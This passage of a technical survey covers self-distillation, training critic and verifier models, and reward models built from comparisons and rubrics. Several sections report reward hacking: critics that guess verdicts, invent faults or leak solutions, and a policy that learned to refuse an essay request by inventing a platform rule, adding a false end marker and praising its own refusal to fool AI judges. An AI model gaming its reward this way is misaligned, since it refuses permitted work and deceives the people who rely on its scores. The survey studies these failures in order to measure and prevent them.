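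This account explains why SDPO looked so good in chemistry. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and a model that has practised all six can answer quickly without exploring. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO learned fast and shortened answers by a factor of up to eight, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. Its scores on separate mathematics tests suffered at every training-set size, and most at the smallest.

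Their results also suggest caution about updating the teacher during training. A student that has learned to sound confident makes an even more confident teacher, and in mathematics even a slowly smoothed teacher did more harm than a frozen one. Hübotter and colleagues had found slow smoothing slightly better than freezing, but they tested on problems that were also in the training set.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to five Qwen3 and Olmo models that write long reasoning, all of which got worse on long reasoning traces. The small OPSD gains in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, because the student there trained with thinking off. A thinking teacher therefore added hesitation to its answers and made them around three to six times longer. The solution in the teacher's prompt seems to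 have limited this effect, since the thinking-off score was 33.1% with it and 44.6% without it. Giving the teacher a different problem's solution had the same effect, which suggests that any finished solution makes the teacher write more briskly, whether or not it gives away the answer.

Self-distillation may also have a simpler problem. It relies on the model recognising its own mistakes once it has read the extra information, but Adhinarta and colleagues cite two other studies in which the teacher, even with this information, could not consistently tell the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

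### Changing the objective

DistIL, the proposal of Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, keeps the informed teacher and replaces the loss. They prove that reverse KL can make a student worse even when the teacher is better on average. Take a problem with three possible answers, and these invented probabilities:

| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
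|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Change under reverse KL | +0.18 | −0.72 | +0.54 | −0.18 |
| Change under forward cross-entropy | +0.45 | −0.55 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

The last two rows show the change per unit of step size for a very small, idealised step. Reverse KL takes the most probability from the mediocre answer, which the student gives far more probability than the teacher does. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer because the student already gave it more weight than the excellent one. Forward cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) log p(v), moves the student straight towards the teacher, so the student's average reward rises whenever the teacher's is higher. In the algebra example, it would change the raw scores of "−9" and "21" by −0.40 and +0.35.

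DistIL also accounts for each token's effect on what follows. If the teacher and student disagree strongly later in the attempt, DistIL lowers the probability of the tokens that led there. SDPO and OPSD don't account for this effect, and Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which that omission leaves the policy with a reward of 1/3 when 2/5 is possible.

The guarantee holds only for small steps on a fixed set of partial solutions, and only if the teacher is better on average and the student can move in the teacher's direction. A student can meet the last condition by memorising the answer to each training problem, so the theorem doesn't address the failure that Adhinarta and colleagues found on other problems. Forward cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a constant, so OPSD already used the forward direction (with its cap on each token), and its updates still pointed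 away from the held-out ones. If DistIL avoids the problem, the credit for later tokens is a more likely reason.

DistIL nonetheless gets better results than its predecessors. On the four sciences, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems and SDPO 46.7%, but the set-up follows SDPO's and so apparently tests on the training problems. The mathematics experiment is more informative because its tests were separate. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 very hard problems with reference solutions. Over five tests, DistIL raised the average from 55.8% to 58.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where OPSD reached 57.1%, and from 66.4% to 68.0% on Qwen3-8B, where OPSD reached 67.4%.

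GRPO gained nothing there, but the problems had been selected so that it couldn't. The comparison also doesn't include a teacher that works without the solution. OPSD's gains were of similar size, and they remained when the solution was removed. Until someone tests DistIL without giving the teacher the solution, its gain can't be credited to the feedback.

### Letting the reward decide

A second kind of repair uses the checker to judge whether an attempt was good and the teacher only to divide the credit among the attempt's tokens. Adhinarta and colleagues call this the main remedy in the literature, and RLSD and RLCSD are two examples. If GRPO gives every token of a failed attempt −0.58, the teacher's disagreement might raise the penalty to −0.87 on "−9" and reduce it to −0.29 on the sound lines. The teacher cannot turn a penalty into a reward, so an overconfident teacher can't make a failed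 attempt more likely just because the attempt is written confidently.

The drawback is that when every attempt fails, all of GRPO's advantages are zero, so the teacher has nothing to reweight. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test these methods, so the argument for them is based on how the methods are designed.

Adding the two signals together is riskier. Hübotter and colleagues mixed nine parts of GRPO's advantage with one part of SDPO's, which helped their smallest model and slightly hurt larger ones, again on problems from the training set. In *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), adding OPSD's loss to GRPO lowered Qwen3.5-2B's success rate on household tasks in a text game from 28.5% to 22.2%. A second model's score on simulated science experiments fell from 32.2 to 13.7. Evidently, a distillation loss that opposes the reward on every token can harm a model even when the reward stays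 in the objective. Cursor also adds the two signals, but limits the distillation to single turns.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives the privileged information to a value function, not to the policy. The value function takes other attempts at the same problem as input and predicts, at each token, how likely the current attempt is to succeed. This avoids teaching the policy to write as if it had seen the answer, because the policy learns only which of its own tokens raised its chances. The value function's prediction error fell by roughly 10% each time the number of attempts it was given doubled, but more accurate predictions don't guarantee a better policy.

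More limited changes to the original method have brought smaller gains. TISD, which lets the teacher start new branches partway through an attempt, beat SDPO on science by 0.8 points under one training budget and 0.3 under another. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest gains in agent tasks from showing the teacher the environment's feedback. It proposes that the model also learn to predict that feedback, much as Song and colleagues did with critiques.

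### When to use it, and what to run beside it

The method is easiest to justify when the feedback is local and the student could have worked it out. A reminder of which tools exist is a good example, because the model will have that information in use. A full solution is harder to justify, because the teacher's confidence then depends on information the student will never have.

This method can also suit a narrow job where the questions in use closely resemble those in training, as in the chemistry set, if nobody needs the model for much else. The extreme case is a single hard problem. Hübotter and colleagues let a model train on its own failures at one programming problem until it found a solution, which took a third as many attempts as repeated sampling for the same chance of success. Memorising is not a problem there, because the developer wants only that one solution.

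For broad mathematical reasoning, the present evidence favours GRPO, or SFT on good solutions where they exist. A developer who still wants to try self-distillation should run these controls:

- Give the teacher no feedback in one run, and another problem's feedback in a second. If the scores hold up, the feedback wasn't the cause of the gain.
- Keep the thinking mode the same for teacher and student, or repeat the run with the teacher's mode switched.
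- Hold out whole problems, and at least one whole subject, as well as some of the tests for each problem.
- Train the GRPO baseline until it stops improving. SDPO's early lead in programming lasted for about 160 steps.
- Track the length of answers and the number of words of doubt alongside accuracy on hard, unseen problems. If all three fall together while the training score rises, the student is probably copying the teacher's confidence.

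## Training and checking the critic

Training on revisions and rereading an attempt with feedback both depend on the quality of the feedback. In most of the experiments so far, the feedback came from a large general-purpose model, often one given an answer key. Developers can also train a critic, but they then need a reward that favours good critiques. A good critique identifies a real error, locates it, and helps the solver (the model that wrote the attempt) produce a better solution.

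A critique can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The examples below are all critiques of the algebra attempt that goes from 3x − 15 = 6 to 3x = −9.

| Critique | Real error? | Right place? | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "There is a mistake in the algebra." | Yes | None given | The solver must search all four lines |
| Invented: "Line 1 is wrong. 5(x − 3) is 5x − 3." | No | No | x = 3, which is also wrong |
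| Correct but unhelpful: "Line 3 does not follow from line 2." | Yes | Yes | A solver that thinks it should subtract 15 does so again |

All three critiques give the right verdict, that the attempt is wrong, so a reward based only on the verdict would score them equally. A reward for successful revisions can also credit the invented critique, because a solver that ignores it and tries again may reach 7.

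### Two critics built to help people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries using SFT on human-written critiques. To test whether the models' critiques helped people find flaws, they had labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Other labellers then looked for faults, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. These labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid was almost the same (71% with the critiques, 73% without), so they weren't simply accepting more bad criticisms.

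Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write answers, judge whether an answer was flawed, and describe the flaw. They found signs that the model could recognise some flawed answers without being able to say what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Newer reasoning models have a similar gap. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven of them requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. When a model's reasoning identified the fault, its final answer did not mention the fault 27% of the time.

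*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning. Knowing about the planted bug made the critiques easier to rank, and critics trained without such bugs did much worse.

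On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

It also invented more problems than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

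reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ selects critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones, mostly because they deleted some of its comments.

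CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either false or too minor to matter much. Second raters who worked without critiques lowered the rating that far for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing the two rates overstates how much the critic helped the reviewer, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and a confident critique may sway its reader.

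### Rewarding the right verdict

The simplest reward for a critic needs no human ranking. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show a model a programming problem and a stored solution, and the model writes a critique that ends in a verdict c. The reward is

R = 1 if c = c\*, and 0 otherwise

where c\* is the verdict from running the program's tests. The aim is to make the model a better programmer, so these exercises replace only 20% of its ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Averaged over five programming scores, Qwen3-4B reached 47.2% with the mixture and 45.7% with ordinary problems alone. Qwen3-8B reached 51.5% and 49.8%. Ruan and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its result on LiveCodeBench, one of the five. Without that test the advantages are 1.2 and 1.9 points, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't account for them. Training on critique exercises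 alone gave Qwen3-4B 44.5%, which is worse than no critique exercises at all.

The verdicts are approximate because a program counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. A critic that finds a real bug that appears only in rare cases may therefore get no reward. The explanation before the verdict doesn't affect the reward.

### Rewarding the revision

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, reward a critic for what the solver does next. The solver stays fixed, reads the critique and revises its attempt. They first tried three rewards on school arithmetic:

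- 1 if the revision is correct, 0 if it is wrong.
- The revision's score minus the first attempt's score.
- 1 if a wrong attempt becomes right, 0.2 if a right attempt stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The first two rewards led to cautious critiques, which preserved correct attempts but produced few repairs. They have similar effects because the first attempt's score is fixed before the critic writes, so subtracting it doesn't change which critique earns the most reward. The third reward led to more aggressive critiques, which turned more correct attempts into incorrect ones.

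Suppose that objecting to an attempt makes the solver repair a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a right one 30% of the time, while approving it changes nothing. Let p be the probability that the attempt is wrong. Under the first reward, objecting has a higher expected reward than approving when 0.3p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 1/2. Under the third, it does when 0.3p > 0.2 × 0.3(1 − p), or p > 1/6, so the critic maximizes its expected reward by objecting to many attempts that are probably right.

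None of the three rewards taught the critic to judge both right and wrong attempts well. Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only a correct verdict, as in Critique-Coder. The second uses

R = r_revision + 0.2 × r_verdict

with a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to its state after the first stage. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both solver and critic. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

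| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Accuracy of verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| SFT | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The 9-point average gain reported in the abstract is relative to the solver alone, and the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage on a 3-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of its verdicts on MATH fell from 82.8% to 77.7%, and the accuracy of the revised answers fell from 48.6% to 47.3%.

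### Averaging over several revisions

One revision is a noisy measure of a critique, because the solver may fail after good advice or succeed after bad. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, sample several. Their method, SCOP, trains one model to attempt, criticise and revise, and gives each critique the reward

R = m/n + h(c)

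A critique's reward is m/n + h(c), where m of the n revisions are correct and h(c) is −1 if the critique is a "hallucination". A critique followed by six correct revisions out of eight has a reward of 0.75, or −0.25 if it is also a hallucination. The best version also added 1 to the reward of critiques that passed the hallucination test.

Their rule counts a critique as a hallucination if it finds fault with an attempt whose final answer is right, or finds no fault with an attempt whose final answer is wrong. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses the invented critique of line 1 above, because that attempt's final answer is wrong. It also penalises a critic that correctly points out two errors that cancel each other out.

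SCOP averaged 68.8% on four mathematics tests with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 78.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 63.4% and 74.8% for the best earlier method. Without the critique reward it scored 64.2% and 73.2%, so that reward seems to account for most of the gain. But Bao and colleagues give two sets of scores for SCOP on MATH. They report 60.4% and 78.6% in the main results, but 57.4% and 76.6% in a breakdown where the other methods' scores are the same as before. SCOP's lead on that test may be two or three points smaller than the main results suggest.

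### Checking that the faults exist

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so a critic of proofs needs another source of reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier that lists a proof's faults and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is a mathematician's. A verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the faults.

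They therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques, and used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The full reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout, R_score is the earlier reward, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a critique that gives the correct score can earn nothing if all the faults it cites are invented.

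The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the training reward, so some of the rise may come from critiques that it rates more highly even though they are no more accurate. New ratings by mathematicians would show how much of the rise comes from more accurate critiques.

### Exposing the shortcuts

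A verdict has only two possible values, so guessing can earn a good deal of reward. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists true-or-false verification among the tasks that invite this, and shows training accuracy rising while test accuracy stalls. Suppose that a solver is right in 70 of 100 attempts, and compare four imaginary critics:

| Critic | Correct verdicts | On right attempts | On wrong attempts | Attempts flagged |
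|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects to everything | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects to 30% at random | 58% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Has some skill | 85% | 90% | 73% | 29% |

Overall accuracy makes a critic that approves everything look better than it is, but separate accuracy figures for right and wrong attempts reveal the problem. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) argues that its critic does not guess in this way, partly because it flags 23% of reasoning steps when about 19% are wrong. That rules out a critic that always gives the same verdict, but a random critic can pass the same test, as the third row shows.

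A critic can reach the right verdict and still give a false explanation for it. Planting errors tests for this directly, because a rater can check whether the critique describes the known bug, as McAleese and colleagues' raters did.

A critic rewarded for the solver's revisions can take a different shortcut by writing out the solution for the solver to copy. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper on CTRL, tries to prevent this with prompts that forbid direct solutions and any mention of the hint given to the critic. Training data can still contain traces of an answer key. The larger model that wrote SCOP's first critiques could see a reference solution, and in one of Bao and colleagues' examples the trained critic calls a step "correct in both solutions" when it should have been given only one. To measure how much the revisions depend on leaked answers,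 a developer can delete the answer and any corrected lines from the critiques, then count the revisions that still succeed. A large drop means the critic is acting as a second solver, which is of little use on problems it can't solve.

A critic can earn more reward by finding fault with everything if the reward counts errors found and ignores false alarms. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that was rewarded for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to produce many criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell. With a second reward, which also penalised criticisms that matched nothing in the human critique, the critic learned late in training to keep repeating the same point.

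This habit can be measured by the share of answers that go from right to wrong after a critique. In Bao and colleagues' breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B, SCOP's critiques turned 11.7% of answers from wrong to right and 6.4% from right to wrong. The second figure was the highest of the five methods, although SCOP had the best net result. *ReCrit* (2026) includes this measurement in the reward, with a large positive weight for correcting a wrong answer, a large negative weight for spoiling a right one, and small weights for leaving an answer right or wrong.

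### Whether critics help people judge

Critics are most valuable for oversight when they let people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. In the experiments with planted flaws and bugs, critics gave some help of this kind, but people could usually confirm a fault once it was pointed out. Critiques are harder to use when people can't check the claims in them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias*. They tested two simple protocols for helping people evaluate an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results provide little evidence about more elaborate protocols.

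In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They often disagreed with a faulty assessment without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so its assessments influenced them about equally in both cases.

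Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but that some types of assistance worked better than others. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that when weaker models acted as judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rounds of argument. It recommends checking, before using such judgements as rewards, that the critic separates right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does and that the judge verifies the critic's claims.

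Companies already use critics on a large scale. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which can search the whole repository and run code. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned it to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed more bugs, and the company's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure shows that programmers found those comments persuasive, but it doesn't measure how many comments were right or how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said one risk is that developers will rely on it too much.

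### When critic and solver are the same model

According to Trębacz (2025), OpenAI's reviewer and the model that writes the code are part of the same Codex model. Using one model for both roles costs less than building a separate critic, but the model may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

Part of the problem is that models often miss errors in their own text that they can correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models either as part of their own answer or as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites its main result, an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, for errors in their own text that they could correct when the text was presented as someone else's. Starting the model's next sentence with a word such as "But" recovered some of the missed corrections, so the models were able to make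 them. *Cross-Context Review* proposes that the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears to be its own.

A new session won't help with errors that the model can't recognise. Ruan and colleagues had Critique-Coder write ten programs for each problem, then judge each one 64 times in a separate prompt. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve Critique-Coder's score. Bao and colleagues trained a critic and solver together in several rounds, and the third-round Qwen critic correctly judged 32.5% of the second-round solver's attempts but only 24.8% of its own. Part of that gap may be because the later solver made fewer easy mistakes.

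Tests of a critic need to control for the extra attempts the solver gets, since these alone can raise its score. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 Nano at high effort criticise the same model at low effort. The low-effort model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 90.0%. But taking the most common of its five answers, without a critic, gave 88.9%, so the critiques added almost nothing on that test. In another pair, a solver that scored 90.2% alone reached at most 80.0% after critiques from a slightly stronger model.

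Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can reduce the problem. Their proof-writing model, when asked to assess its own proof in the same response, tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it with this reward, leaving out the format term:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model accurately assesses it as worthless, and 0 if the model labels it correct. The trained model then worked on 24 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, revising its proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or the attempts ran out. The proofs that mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model had usually identified the real faults itself.

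Repeated checks work well against flaws that the model sometimes detects, but they can't catch flaws that it always misses. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 independent checks will catch it 99.9% of the time. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier. A proof got the top score if no check found a genuine fault, so if the verifier always missed a flaw, the next verifier would learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues compared samples of these labels with experts' judgements and found good agreement.

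## Rewards from comparisons and rubrics

A verifiable reward requires a task whose results a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software can have several good outcomes, and that no program can recognise them all. For such tasks, developers have people or models judge the answers and train the policy on the judgements. The score is only an estimate of quality, so the policy also learns behaviour that raises the score without improving the answers.

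### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. The policy, usually after SFT, writes several answers to each prompt, and people say which of two answers is better.
2. A second language model, altered to output a single number, learns to score the preferred answers higher. This is the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score r, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

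objective = average r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

One failed attempt at the algebra problem stops at "3x − 15 = 6", and another goes on to x = −3. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives the unfinished attempt a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Training minimises −log P for the choice the rater made. That loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the unfinished attempt and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, so choices the model gave a low probability change it most. Adding 10 to every score would make no difference, because the formula uses only the gap.

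Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with a model making the comparisons. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as part of constitutional AI. People wrote a short list of principles instead of judging each harmful answer. A model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions with SFT. A model then chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and Anthropic trained the reward model on those choices.

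### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. *MPPO* (2024) gives the formula that results from solving this for r:

r = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

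Here π_ref is the starting policy. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula can use the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores:

loss = − log σ(β [change in log π(preferred) − change in log π(rejected)])

The changes are measured from the starting policy, and σ(z) means 1 / (1 + e^−z).

For reasoning, the pairs can be correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. A weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the correct solution. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the correct solution by 5 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 5. The difference is 10, the gap in reward is 1, and the loss is 0.31. If training instead lowers the two log-probabilities by 5 and 15, respectively, the loss is the same.

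Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added an SFT term on the correct solution, − log π(preferred) divided by the solution's length. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school arithmetic problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and made up to ten pairs per problem, each matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. They then trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process with the new model's solutions.

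| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8 |
| SFT on the data set's solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 |
| One round with twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 |

Combining DPO and SFT worked much better than using either alone. Without the added term, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during training. With SFT alone, wrong solutions became more probable along with correct ones. Fresh pairs from the updated model also helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

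These scores are now of historical interest, and since a checker sorted the solutions, GRPO could have used all the information in the pairs. Later work has used DPO where imitation stops helping. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that more SFT on reasoning by Qwen3-32B made its open model worse, but pairing the same reasoning with even weaker responses and training with DPO gave a useful signal again. The difference in quality within a pair was mainly what mattered, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) confirms that this also holds for problems with checkable answers.

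### How much a comparison conveys

A comparison of two whole answers provides at most one bit of information, however long the answers are, and less when raters are unsure. If raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, each choice provides only 0.16 bits about which answer is better.

The returns on collecting more comparisons also diminish quickly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of K from its starting point:

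gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the measured gains closely followed the square root of log M. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the gain by only about 41%.

A reward model trained on these limited judgements can give a graded score to any number of new attempts, including answers to questions that have no answer key. It can also give different scores to attempts that all fail. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the two algebra attempts get GRPO advantages of +1 and −1 instead of zero.

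Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would give the same advantages as scores that are far apart, so a meaningless difference can cause a full-sized update. The score also covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't show where the error is unless raters compare individual steps.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a list of typically seven or eight criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer. A judge model then checks the policy's answer against each one, and the reward is

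r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units for full correction, but the dose in the reference answer is about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The table shows the scores for a hypothetical answer in which the calculation is correct but the recommended dose is the full 780 units.

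| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | – | – |
| Explains why correction should be partial | 0.7 | – | – |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | – | Met |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | – | – |
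| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | – | – |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Even the strict judge gives partial credit to a dangerous answer. Partial credit is useful early in training, when every answer may be poor, but it also lets a policy earn reward without getting the main point right.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on another 1,000. In the version shown here, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum.

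| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric raised scores by about eight points over plain ratings, and using both raised them by twelve. So a developer who already has good reference answers gains only about four points from turning them into rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and, in the main experiments, also graded the HealthBench answers, which favours policies that have learned what it tends to score highly. On multiple-choice science questions, a more independent test, the rubric improved on plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

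Rubrics can also supplement a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A conventional reward model outputs a number directly, while a generative reward model writes its assessment as text, often after a chain of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning makes such judges safer to train against. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores, some directly and others after imitating the large model's reasoning. The reasoning judges then received further training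 with GRPO, using the reward 1 − (predicted score − true score)² / 81.

On stored answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the standard, gpt-oss-120b, slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). But the reasoning judge worked better as a source of rewards. Policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, and larger judges only delayed the fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's standard as well.

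But the best of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to exploit both judges. When asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade essays, added a false marker for the end of its response, and then praised the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the policy scored 89.6%, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Agreement between independent judges is therefore weak evidence of quality when a policy was trained against a similar judge.

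### Human and AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. Gao and colleagues needed so many comparisons that they replaced people with a large reward model, and most later experiments on the subject have done the same. Reasoning judges still need a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy, and training took about six times as long when the judge compared attempts in pairs as when it scored each one separately.

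The best models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders on medical and scientific criteria. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, within the range reported for human graders. Cheaper judges are less reliable. Measured against the majority verdict of those three models, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% of each.

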